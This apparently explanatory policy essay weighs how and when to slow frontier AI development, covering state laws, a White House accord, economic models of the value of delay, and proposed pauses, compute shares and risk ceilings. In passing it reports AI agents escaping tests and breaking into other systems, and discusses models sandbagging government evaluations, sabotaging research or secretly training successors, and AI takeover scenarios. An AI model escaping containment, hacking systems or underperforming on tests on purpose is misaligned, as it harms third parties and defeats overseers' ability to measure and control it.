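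New York's legislature approved fines of up to $10 million for a first violation of the RAISE Act, but the final version allows only $1 million. Lobbying may have helped lower the figure, but Governor Kathy Hochul also wanted the law to resemble California's, which has the same limit. Not all the companies lobbied against regulation. Anthropic supported SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315.

The argument about losing a race has some force against rules that would slow development. Winter and Bullock accept this much, noting that authoritarian states would almost certainly continue AI research if democracies restricted theirs. The argument has much less force against the state laws that Congress and Trump tried to block, because a company can publish a safety policy and report an incident without noticeably reducing its lead.

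### A promise at the White House

On 29 September 2026, 17 days after Amodei called for a slower pace, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" in the title means AI in general, not AI that far surpasses people. Trump had ordered federal agencies that day to use the term as their name for AI.

The signatories were Amodei, Brockman, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the two-page text recommends four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

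1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and tries to ensure that they do not hack other systems.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

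The accord creates no legal duties, and Trump called it "morally binding". TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) found no penalty for breaking it. Companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private. The accord also sets no limit on how fast companies may develop AI.

Voluntary agreements can be made quickly, and this one responded to tests, disclosed by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, in which their models reached systems they should not have. But seven companies had already promised President Biden in July 2023 that they would let outsiders test their models before release, and three years later the federal government was still relying on promises. The new accord states that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but Trump told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

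### Prepare, or regulate now?

Winter and Bullock think governments should avoid strict rules for now and spend heavily on the ability to regulate later, an approach they call "radical optionality". They argue that governments have usually been bad at predicting technology and that a mistaken law is hard to undo. But a government needs years to recruit experts and set up secure testing, so it must begin before it knows what rules it will want.

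They would require companies to report safety information to a federal agency, protect employees who warn of serious dangers, and pay for more government testing. They think the stakes are so high that a programme with a 95 per cent chance of achieving nothing could still be worth its price. They also favour if-then rules, which a legislature passes in advance but which take effect only when a specified danger appears.

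Until recently Amodei held a similar position. He feared that early laws would create pointless work and miss the main risks, as he had seen happen with Anthropic's own safety policy. He writes that a company given a fixed list of requirements could easily spend 95 per cent of its compliance effort on things that turn out to matter very little. Anthropic therefore campaigned first for laws requiring companies to disclose more.

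In June 2026, Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that this was no longer enough. He wrote that AI could go from "an amusing toy" to the equivalent of a country full of geniuses in the several years Congress can take to act. Claude Mythos Preview's ability to find security flaws had convinced him that serious risks had arrived, and he thought policy was already at least a year behind.

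Amodei proposes regulating AI much as the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test each powerful model for risks in cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could then block the release of a model that failed. He would leave stricter measures until AI posed a threat to humanity.

Both sides want rules to follow the evidence, and they differ mainly over how much evidence there already is. Winter and Bullock also discuss Mythos Preview, but they draw a smaller conclusion. They say that releasing a similar model without warning would probably have been legal, so employees who report such dangers need protection. They accept that firm regulation could become necessary once AI poses dire risks to the public. They wrote in April, before AI agents escaped from tests and broke into other companies, and those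 incidents make it harder to argue that it is still too early for binding rules.

Within weeks of Amodei's essay, the same incidents showed that his main remedy, a power to block releases, did not address the most urgent problem. That power would not have stopped the breaches, because they happened while the companies were still testing their models. By November he was also proposing limits on how soon a company could use a new model for its own research.

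To deal with this kind of surprise, Winter and Bullock want an agency, not the legislature, to define which models a law covers, since an agency can revise a definition faster. Europe's experience suggests that delegation can move the delay elsewhere. The EU left the technical details of its high-risk rules to standards bodies and much of the enforcement to national authorities, and both were late. An if-then rule can also be delayed, because somebody must establish that the danger has appeared, and a company with a model to sell may dispute it. Compulsory reporting would help by giving officials the evidence before they needed it.

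An agency that could stop a model within days would shorten the lag most, but it could also abuse that power. Winter and Bullock left broader emergency powers out of their plan for this reason, citing the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic from defence supply chains. They note that such an exclusion might be the right response to a real emergency, but here the government seemed to be punishing the company for its position in a contract negotiation. Amodei, whose company was excluded, still wants the government to be able to block a model, but only over the four risks he names and with safeguards against political favouritism.

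## When is delay worth its cost?

An agency that can block a dangerous AI model can also delay medicines that the model might have helped to find. About 170,000 people die every day, and some researchers expect superintelligence to prevent most of these deaths by curing disease and reversing ageing. Delay postpones those benefits, but it may also lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone. Gan's "value of a month" counts only what the companies gain and lose from delay, so it excludes the effects on patients.

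### The price of one year

About 170,000 people die each day, which adds up to 62 million a year, or 0.75 per cent of the world's population. Suppose a safe superintelligence would prevent all these deaths, an unsafe one would kill everybody, and a launch today has a 20 per cent chance of being unsafe. The people who die during a year's delay would have had an 80 per cent chance of being saved, so the expected loss from the delay is about 0.6 per cent of humanity (0.75 × 0.8). The delay saves lives on balance if it cuts the risk of an unsafe launch by more than 0.6 percentage points, to below 19.4 per cent.

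That threshold depends heavily on whose welfare counts.

| Whose welfare counts | Loss from a year's delay | Fall in risk needed, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Someone with a 5% chance of dying this year | 5% chance of missing the cure | About 4 |
| Everyone now alive | 0.75% of them die | 0.6 |
| All future people, if other dangers threaten extinction | 0.1% chance of extinction from another cause | 0.08 |
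| A healthy 20-year-old | 0.07% chance of missing the cure | 0.06 |
| All future people, if nothing else threatens extinction | One year of a future lasting a million years | 0.00008 |

The third row assumes that superintelligence would end the other dangers. Binder (2021) weighs AI against such dangers in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, and was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few per cent. Binder adds that selfish people who want to survive should accept even more risk, so giving them better safety techniques may not always reduce the danger.

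### Growth against extinction

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk of extinction faster economic growth is worth. In the simplest version, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption at a rate *g* and has a chance *δ* of killing everyone. Society should continue until

*v* = *g*/*δ*,

where *v* is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Americans value a year of life at around $250,000 and consume about $40,000, so *v* is now about 6. If AI brings 10 per cent growth at a risk of 1 per cent a year, *g*/*δ* is 10, and society should carry on until people are rich enough for *v* to reach 10. If the risk is 2 per cent, *g*/*δ* is 5, already below 6, and society should stop at once.

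How soon *v* reaches 10 depends on *γ*, the number economists use for how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. When *γ* is 1, doubling someone's income does them the same amount of good however rich they are. People would then use the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and run a one-in-three risk of extinction. When *γ* is 2, extra money loses its value faster, and people would stop after 4.5 years, having run a 4 per cent risk of extinction.

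In a second version, society chooses once whether to use AI or never use it, and all the risk comes at the start. The table shows the highest risk worth taking when *γ* is 2.

| What AI brings | Death rate unchanged | Death rate halved |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of 10% a year | 4.9% | 29.0% |
| Unlimited consumption at once | 7.1% | 30.4% |

In Jones's model in *The AI Dilemma*, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years greatly increases the risk worth accepting, but even infinite wealth hardly changes it. The case for accepting a large risk therefore depends much more on medical advances than on economic growth. Jones does not model waiting for the risk to fall, but says that it may be best. Houlden (2024) extended the model to include pauses, and a 2025 correction to the code showed that pausing is the best choice in some cases.

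### Waiting to find out

Delay can also be useful when it does nothing to make a technology safer. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study a technology that every industry could adopt but that may turn out to be harmful. Nobody knows at first whether a disaster is coming. If one is, it arrives at a rate *λ*, so every quiet year makes it a little less likely that there will be one at all. The probability of an eventual disaster, *μ*, changes at the rate

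d*μ*/d*t* = −*λμ*(1 − *μ*).

In their example, *μ* starts at 20 per cent, and if a disaster is coming, it takes an average of 20 years to arrive. By this formula, *μ* falls to about 8 per cent after 20 years without a disaster and 3 per cent after 40.

When a disaster strikes, an industry that uses the new technology may be unable to give it up. The chance of that is *η*. Let *A* be an industry's output with the old technology and *B* its output with the new one, growing at rates *a* and *b*. Let *ρ* be the discount rate and *D* the damage as a multiple of *B*. In the version they use for their example, the industry should adopt the new technology when

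*B* − *A* > *μλη* × [*A*/(*ρ* − *a*) + (*D* − 1)*B*/(*ρ* − *b*)].

The left side is this year's gain in output. The right side is the chance that a disaster traps the industry this year, multiplied by everything it would then lose in later years.

They set the discount rate at 4 per cent, the old technology's growth at 2 per cent, *η* at one half and the damage at between one and five times output. If the new technology grows by 2.6 per cent a year, full adoption should take about 40 years. If it grows by 3.8 per cent, adoption should take almost 60. Surprisingly, faster growth calls for slower adoption, because the damage grows along with the technology. At a 4 per cent discount rate, a permanent loss that starts at $1 a year is equivalent to losing $71 today if it grows by 2.6 per cent a year and $500 if it grows by 3.8 per cent. When the damage is smaller than the output, faster growth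 instead justifies faster adoption.

The 60-year figure is fragile because growth of 3.8 per cent is so close to the discount rate that any permanent loss looks enormous. Some of the delay also comes from assuming that the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so there is nothing to gain from adopting it immediately. The formula in the paper's *Online Appendix* implies that the first industries should switch after about 18 years in the slower case and 9 in the faster one.

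Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that society learns just as quickly whether or not it uses the technology. If using it speeds up learning, they say, it may make sense to experiment in a few industries first. Their model concerns where people use AI, so it supports a longer delay for the most dangerous uses more strongly than it supports a halt to training.

In the model, unregulated companies adopt a technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. A tax that varied by industry would correct this, and a temporary ban on the most harmful uses would help. The economist Joshua Gans finds that making companies pay for harm afterwards often works better than restricting them in advance. Liability works much less well for harm that nobody can reverse or pay for.

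### The interests of people alive today

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an illness that will otherwise be fatal. He counts only people who already exist. Without superintelligence they have 40 more years on average. With it they might keep the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old indefinitely, which would give them about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, launching it today is better for them than never launching it when

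(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

or when *x* is below 97 per cent. If superintelligence extended life by only 20 years, the limit would be 33 per cent.

A delay is different from never launching, so Bostrom also works out the best time to wait. Let *p* be the risk today and *r* the rate at which safety research reduces it. Let *m* be the yearly death rate before superintelligence (1/40) and *n* the rate afterwards (1/1,400). The best wait in years is

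*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m* + *r*)/(*m* − *n*)],

or zero if the result is negative. These are some of the waits given in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*:

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk today 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No wait | No wait | No wait | No wait |
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
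| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The yearly falls are relative, so a 10 per cent fall means a drop from 20 to 18 per cent in the first year. Waits are longest when progress is moderate, because very slow progress makes waiting pointless and very fast progress soon makes further waiting unnecessary.

The formula probably makes these waits too short. Bostrom turns a life expectancy of 40 years into a constant death rate of 2.5 per cent a year, but only about 0.75 per cent of people now die each year, because most deaths among people alive today are decades away. An early year of delay therefore means less than a third as many deaths as in the model. With a death rate of 0.75 per cent, the 8-month wait in the table becomes about 11 years. That overcorrects a little, since the death rate will rise as today's population ages, but the conclusion that most delays should be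 short still depends a good deal on the constant 2.5 per cent rate.

The calculation is also open to a moral objection, because it treats a 90 per cent risk of extinction the same as the certain death of 90 per cent of the population. By that reasoning, it would be right to kill nine people in ten so that the tenth could live for 1,400 years. Jones makes the same simplification and notes that many people would want to be more careful with extinction. The mathematician Olle Häggström (*Full speed ahead*) calls Bostrom's paper an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent. Bostrom says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and he leaves future generations for later work.

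### Why the answers differ

The most startling figures, such as Bostrom's 97 per cent, compare superintelligence now with no superintelligence ever. Jones makes the same comparison and finds that a risk of up to 91 per cent is worth taking if society hardly discounts the future and AI halves the death rate. Neither figure is a reason to refuse a ten-year delay, because people would still get longer lives after a successful delay.

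Discounting can favour either waiting or launching immediately. In Bostrom's basic model it favours waiting, because it shrinks the value of the centuries that superintelligence might add. If the starting risk is 50 per cent and safety progress is 1 per cent a year, a discount rate of 3 per cent changes the best choice from an immediate launch to a 29-year wait. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, the best choice is an immediate launch again, because people who discount the future want the better life sooner.

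Counting future generations usually favours caution, as the one-year table suggests. Bostrom recalls arguing in 2003 that even very long delays can be right on this view if they reduce extinction risk. In Jones's model, giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent when AI brings unlimited wealth but does not lengthen lives. The 91 per cent figure applies only when future generations also live longer and the alternative is that none of them ever do.

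For a delay of a few years, the most important disagreement is over how quickly the danger falls. Jones holds the risk constant. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the danger stays the same and people only learn whether it exists. Bostrom lets research reduce it at whatever rate the reader chooses. To benefit people now alive, a year's delay would need to lower a 20 per cent risk by 0.6 percentage points. If the risk falls by a tenth in that year, it drops 2 points, more than three times what is needed. If it falls by only a hundredth, it drops 0.2 points, and the delay harms them more than it helps them. In Gan's main example, a year of safety research would bring a 20 per cent risk down to about 8 per cent. All of these rates are assumptions, and nobody has measured the real one.

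### Would the danger simply come later?

Chips can pile up during a pause in AI training, creating what researchers call a compute overhang. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* defines this as how much leading laboratories could quickly improve their systems if they wanted to and were allowed to. If a company's compute doubles every six months, a two-year pause in training leaves it with 16 times as much as it had at the start. The company might then resume progress at the old pace or leap to where it would have been without the pause.

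*Against “argument from overhang risk”* distinguishes two versions of this objection. One is that a pause gains less time than it appears to, which is clearly true if companies can catch up. The other is that a pause does net harm, which needs a further argument because safety researchers would still have had the two years. The usual argument is that a sudden jump gives people no chance to learn from weaker systems on the way.

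Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want a global ban on building superintelligence. In *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, they argue that racing doesn't prevent jumps in AI capability, because an AI that needed much of the world's compute might soon find a way to run thousands of copies on the same chips. They also point out that Sam Altman used the overhang argument in 2023 to justify moving fast, then hurried to build far more hardware.

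A pause can also cover chips. Under the AI Futures Project's Plan A, a proposed agreement between the United States and China, if the deal broke down, each side could destroy the computing power that the other had built since the deal, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, describes this as an answer to the researcher Tom Davidson, who compares stockpiled chips to dry tinder. It answers Davidson's objection only if both governments believe the threat, and a false accusation of cheating could also lead to attacks on data centres.

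### Would someone worse take the lead?

If only careful developers delay, a careless one may take the lead. Suppose that a year of extra work would cut the leader's risk from 20 to 15 per cent, but might let a rival with a 40 per cent risk finish first. The delay raises the total risk if the rival's chance of overtaking is above one in five, even before counting the people who die during the year. Bostrom lists other versions of the problem, such as work moving into secret programmes, or into military ones if a pause exempts national security.

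He is more favourable to a leader that uses part of its lead to take precautions. Such a pause needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. But he judged early in 2026 that leads were only a few months long, so the pause must also be short. The objection is therefore strong against a long delay by one company, but much weaker against a rule that also binds its rivals.

### Would a pause ever end?

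A temporary pause could become permanent. Bostrom compares decision-makers to a swimmer at the edge of cold water who fully intends to go in, but never right now. Leaders who are neither old nor ill can keep choosing to wait, and by the time they are old, younger leaders may have replaced them. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* raises the concern that calls for regulation will grow more extreme as AI improves.

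In Bostrom's calculation for people alive today, a permanent ban on advanced AI is almost as bad as a catastrophe, because they would have 40 more years of life instead of 1,400. If a pause would halve a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe, a chance of about one in nine that the pause never ended would cancel the benefit. For people who care most about humanity's survival, a ban is far better than extinction, and a later generation could repeal it.

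The earlier pauses in nuclear testing and biology all ended, but none of them had a worldwide system of enforcement. Bostrom expects competition to prevent endless postponement in most cases, and worries more about cases where a single developer dominates or an international body has wide discretion. Setting a date for the pause to end unless governments vote to extend it would reduce the danger of endless postponement.

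### Does safety research need the newest models?

A pause could deprive safety researchers of the systems they most need to study. *An AI slowdown is better than a pause*, a 2026 forum post, compares making future AI safe today to making jet airliners safe while working on propeller planes. One reply is that researchers still had plenty of safety problems to solve in existing models, since AI agents broke out of tests that summer. Another is that if research does stall for lack of better models, governments can lift the pause and let capabilities rise slowly.

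One commenter proposes developing AI in steps and pausing after each one until scientists broadly agree that they understand the strongest existing models. This would give researchers new systems to study while keeping capabilities from getting far ahead of their understanding. It would also require someone to decide when scientists understood the models well enough to continue.

### Early or late?

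If researchers learn most from the newest AI systems, a month of delay is worth more late in development. Bostrom builds this into a second model. In one scenario, the risk falls by 5 per cent a year until AGI is ready to launch. Researchers can then test the real system and use it to help them, so the risk falls by 70 per cent a year for almost four months, then by 25 per cent a year for the next 12 months. After that, the rate drops to 5 per cent a year and later to 2.

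At those rates, 16 months of research would cut a 20 per cent risk to about 10.5 per cent if done after AGI is ready, but only to 18.7 per cent if done before. If AGI would otherwise be five years away, the best plan in the model, which Bostrom summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to build it immediately, pause for 1.3 years and launch 3.7 years earlier than expected.

Both the burst of safety progress and developers' ability to control a finished but unreleased system are assumptions, however, and the escapes of 2026 make the second harder to believe. A system dangerous enough to justify a pause may also be too dangerous to keep running in a laboratory for 16 months. During that time, spies could steal it or its owners could use it to build a successor.

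Stopping late may also be harder politically. *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, written in July 2026, warns that more money will be at stake by then, though it allows that job losses could turn the public against AI and make a pause easier. Timing is also a problem, because in Gan's example most of the danger falls in the last three months, and even California's reporting law took longer than that.

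Slowing AI development throughout would avoid the need to choose when to slow down. The forum post on slowdowns suggests stretching a year's progress at the 2025 rate over 5 to 10 years, and the AI Futures Project wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). But much of the delay would come while AI was still fairly safe. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, felipecalerof would use limits that tighten as needed, to get more time at the most dangerous levels of capability.

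The best time to delay also depends on whether delaying now makes it harder or easier to delay later. *Slowing AI* points out that a company can give up its lead only once, whereas policies that slow AI now make similar policies more likely in future. Companies should therefore keep most of their lead for the final stages. Governments have more reason to begin early, because the inspectors they train and the powers they test during a short first delay will still be available for a longer one. But Bostrom warns that if people decide an early pause was pointless, they may refuse a later one when it is needed.

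## How could one country slow its AI companies?

A government that wants to slow its AI companies has to decide what to limit, decide who will check compliance, and expect the companies to look for ways around the limit. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that "pacing" became popular before anyone had settled what it meant or how to enforce it.

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, offered proposals it calls tentative for how the United States could slow its AI companies. The government could order a complete pause, require companies to devote minimum shares of their compute to customers and safety research, keep the newest models out of AI research, or limit the risk each company may run. The group would start with the pause, which is the easiest to set up, then use either the compute shares or the restriction on new models, but not both.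 It would end with the risk limit, which it considers the best option if done well and the hardest to run.

### A pause in which computers only serve customers

The AI Futures Project thinks the government could impose a pause with almost no preparation. During the pause, companies could use their compute only to serve outside customers, and any computers those customers didn't need would stand idle. Companies could not train new frontier models, but they would still earn money from existing ones.

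Outside auditors with broad access to a company's systems would check that its computers were really serving customers. If the penalties for cheating were harsh enough, employee interviews and whistleblower protection might suffice. A company could still generate large amounts of training data before the pause, and its engineers could keep making existing models cheaper to run. The pause would also stop safety research that needs a lot of compute, unless someone could reliably separate it from capabilities research.

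How much a pause delays AI development depends on when it happens. Gan's formula for arrival dates implies that a six-month pause at the start of the takeoff period would postpone the end of that period by less than two and a half months, because companies would resume work with twice as much compute. The same pause three months before the end would postpone it by about five months. A government that used up its pause early could therefore gain little time unless it also limited the growth of compute.

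### Minimum shares for customers and safety

Under the second option, a company might have to use at least 70 per cent of its compute to serve customers and at least 25 per cent for safety research that it publishes. That would leave at most 5 per cent for making its models more capable, compared with 50 per cent in Gan's main example. A safety minimum alone would slow companies much less, because racing companies in Gan's model put all their remaining compute into capability research.

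Auditors would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, since many projects are both. The AI Futures Project proposes avoiding this problem by requiring companies to publish the code and results. A company that used compute meant for safety research to improve its models would then pay the whole cost but share the benefit with all its competitors.

But a company that has to publish everything may avoid running safety experiments on its best models, because the code would reveal how they work. The group would therefore exempt some material, such as code that reveals a model's design, and let auditors decide on requests for other exemptions. It would start with a minimum of about 5 per cent, so that little would be lost if companies spent it all on capabilities, and raise it once the system worked.

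A company could get around the customer share by having an outside firm use the company's model to generate training data and send it back, or by training on records of its customers' conversations. The AI Futures Project proposes that companies agree to do neither.

The government would also test unreleased models and adjust the shares if progress was too fast. Companies might train their models to do badly on the tests, which researchers call sandbagging. Auditors could look for this by giving a model extra training on the tested tasks, to bring out any hidden abilities, and by using AI to search the company's research records.

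The group assumes that the safety research would still advance capabilities as much as another 5 per cent of compute would. With the equivalent of 10 per cent of compute advancing capabilities, Gan's formula gives a takeoff period of about 28 months instead of 18. In Gan's model, this lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 52 per cent, not counting the benefit of the extra safety research. According to the AI Futures Project, the drawback of fixed shares is that most of the added time comes while models are still relatively weak.

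### Keeping new models out of AI research

The third option targets recursive self-improvement. Companies could sell a new model as soon as they liked, but for AI research they could use only models that had finished training at least nine months earlier. A company's researchers would be three generations behind if it finished a new model every three months, but only one generation behind if it finished one every nine months.

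The rule would therefore slow a fast takeoff much more than a slow one. The AI Futures Project forecasts that progress under the rule would be faster than under the compute shares while models are weak, and slower once they are strong. People who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself may find the rule easier to accept, because if they are right it will have little effect. The rule would also delay the point when a model could sabotage research or secretly train its successor to share its goals.

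Auditors would have to look at what a model was doing and decide whether it counted as AI research. Some cases would be difficult, such as a new model that repairs the software a company uses both to serve customers and to train its next system. The group would like to exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but only if companies could not use the exemptions to disguise other AI research.

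### A ceiling on risk

All of these limits restrict speed as a stand-in for danger. Under the fourth option, the government would limit the danger itself. Several outside organisations would have the same access to each company as an employee, and would estimate the chance that the company's work over a coming period would lead to an existential catastrophe. The government would average their estimates, using the same weights for every company, and require each company's average to stay below a ceiling.

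A company could then move faster if it showed that doing so was safe. Unlike a limit on compute, this would also give the company a reason to use a safer but less efficient design, or to withdraw a model that it caught trying to influence the training of its successor.

The AI Futures Project illustrates the limits of regulation by one country with a scenario in which takeoff would last 18 months at full speed and carry a 75 per cent chance that AI irreversibly takes over. The group thinks regulation could cut this chance to around 40 per cent while keeping the United States ahead of China. It says that, with three frontier companies, that means a risk of roughly 1 per cent per company per month.

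If the takeoff still lasts 18 months, limiting each of three companies to a 1 per cent risk per month would hold their combined risk to about 42 per cent. At full speed, each company's risk would average about 2.5 per cent per month. But a slowdown lengthens the takeoff. Over 30 months, the same limit would allow a combined risk of about 60 per cent, and keeping the total at 40 per cent would require a monthly limit of just under 0.6 per cent per company. A regulator would therefore need to limit total risk as well as monthly risk.

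Even 1 per cent is very high by the standards of other industries. The AI Futures Project notes that American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. A 1 per cent risk spread over the hours of a month is about 14,000 times that rate, and the catastrophe would be far worse than a plane crash. The group nevertheless thinks companies might find the 1 per cent ceiling extremely hard to meet, because a training run could produce a more capable model than anyone expected.

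This option also depends on judgment more than the others do. METR has published a risk report on several companies, but it lacks the numerical estimates that a ceiling would require. Companies would press the assessors for low figures, and it would be hard to prove that an assessor had given in. A focus on the coming months could lead companies to neglect safety research that takes years to produce results.

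### Would slowing down let China win?

The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at about four to eight months, but estimates that China would need around a year to catch up if American companies stopped. Chinese companies train their models partly on the outputs of American ones and use methods that Americans discovered, so they would slow down too if American companies did. If China came close to overtaking the United States, the United States could speed up again.

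American companies are also poorly protected against spies from a hostile state. If a company races to build a very powerful model, China may steal it, so time spent on security could leave the United States with a larger lead. This is the better answer to the objection because it holds even for someone who cares only about staying ahead. The one-year estimate is a judgment about conditions in 2026, and it would shrink if Chinese companies came to rely less on American research.

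The same estimate limits what one country can achieve. By the group's own reckoning, a purely American slowdown gains about a year at most.

### Amodei's plan

Amodei's September essay set out three steps. Each frontier company would admit outside evaluators, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of development, and democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He compared such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

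The second step may conflict with antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors that reduce competition. A promise by rival companies to improve their products more slowly could look like such an agreement. Amodei accepted that some of the most useful forms of coordination would need government support. A law that limits every company avoids this problem because the companies don't have to agree with each other.

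In November Amodei turned to such a law. He still thought that stopping AI development was neither possible nor desirable, but said that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. As Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises them, with the waiting period taken from the essay itself, his five principles would work as follows:

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start to train a frontier model or use one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
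2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, test models for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and national security risks. The government can block a release or a training run.
3. Outside evaluators work inside each company with nearly an employee's access.
4. A company waits, at first for 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones.
5. A qualified agency blocks the training or deployment of models that pass a capability threshold without matching safety and security.

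The power to block training closes a gap in Amodei's June proposals, which let the government act only before a release. For the fifth principle, he also considered limiting the compute that companies use for capability research. According to Johnson, he prefers thresholds because a company can get past one by making its models safer. The AI Futures Project makes a similar argument for a risk ceiling. Both approaches are weak in that someone must judge whether the safeguards are good enough. A compute limit would be easier to check, though cruder.

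Amodei's June proposals had already exposed Anthropic to the charge of regulatory capture, in which a company shapes the rules to suit itself. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse the company of using strict rules to lock in its dominance. Amodei's answer is to exempt companies that are not at or near the frontier. Lawfare also notes that he has repeatedly insisted that regulation should put fewer hurdles in front of small companies. The exemption weakens the objection by protecting start-ups while they stay small, but doesn't remove it, because a start-up that reached the frontier would have to pay for tests and evaluators just as it began to threaten Anthropic.

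### Fourteen days, 90 days or nine months

The waiting period in Amodei's fourth principle is a shorter version of the AI Futures Project's nine-month rule. Nine months is at least three times as long as the starting point Amodei proposes for the law, and about 19 times as long as the 14 days Anthropic has adopted for itself.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates the total delay from a 14-day wait per AI generation. If AI needed six more generations to escape human control, the waits would add 84 days. Likewise, the legal waiting period would add 12 to 18 months, and a nine-month wait would add four and a half years. These are upper limits because Häggström assumes that research stops during each wait, whereas researchers could carry on with the previous model.

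Häggström thinks a company that might destroy the world should stop regardless of what its rivals do. Parekh reports that Anthropic's safety and security teams can use a new model during the company's wait, so Anthropic will have to distinguish safety research from capability research, which the AI Futures Project expects to be difficult. Anthropic may lengthen the wait later, but the 14-day trial may be most useful for showing where the rule is hard to apply.

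Anthropic announced the trial a few weeks after saying that AI was speeding up its research enough to meet the company's own threshold for a dramatic acceleration (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). It has also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Amodei will extend the six-week training delay if he isn't satisfied with the company's safety and security by January. He calls six weeks "very substantial" for an industry in which the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

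### Testing without a power to stop

OpenAI would give the government less power. In June, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposed that the most capable models undergo a federal evaluation before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would carry out the evaluation and recommend changes, but could not block the release. The developer would publish the findings and its response, then decide for itself whether to release the model. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

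The deadline protects companies from an agency that delays models because it lacks staff. But a government could also weaken the whole system by underfunding CAISI, as the EU may have done with its AI Office. OpenAI's plan includes annual audits and regular outside checks on the AI that companies use internally, including how much that AI contributes to AI research. Officials would learn from these checks how fast the technology was moving, but they would need another law to slow it down.

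On 30 November, hours after Amodei's second essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's statement on human control. OpenAI proposed "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" and said companies should show that their safeguards are sufficient before passing each new capability threshold. It suggested tracking progress by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The education writer Stephen Downes called this a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

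That is too harsh on the second principle, which resembles Amodei's fifth. The larger difference is over enforcement. Parekh points out that OpenAI's statement gives the government no role and includes no waiting period. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman want the laboratories to agree on the limits. Such an agreement could run into the antitrust problem Amodei described, and any company could abandon it. OpenAI's June document does ask for legal certainty that companies may work together on safety, but its examples are shared methods and warnings, not a shared speed limit.

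The AI Futures Project thinks voluntary limits could work if every company trusted the same risk assessments. The race would then resemble a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each company could slow down a little and see whether the others followed. But a single company could still restart the race by breaking the agreement.

### The bill that leaked

On 16 October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), a model could be blocked only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators registered with the Commerce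 Department would have to report such a risk within 72 hours of completing an assessment.

*Anthropic wrote its own AI safety bill* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) describes a bill under which a federal judge would decide whether to stop an AI model, because the Commerce Department could not do so by itself. The bill would also override some state laws on disclosure and incident reporting.

The takeover of the internet that Amodei feared in September would easily have exceeded the damage limit, but a judge might well have found that a danger 6 to 12 months away was not "imminent".

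Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that Anthropic's draft AI safety bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, and could even make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is now. Anthropic first defended the draft as sensible policy. After the criticism, it said that the wording on state laws was not precise enough and that it would revise it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

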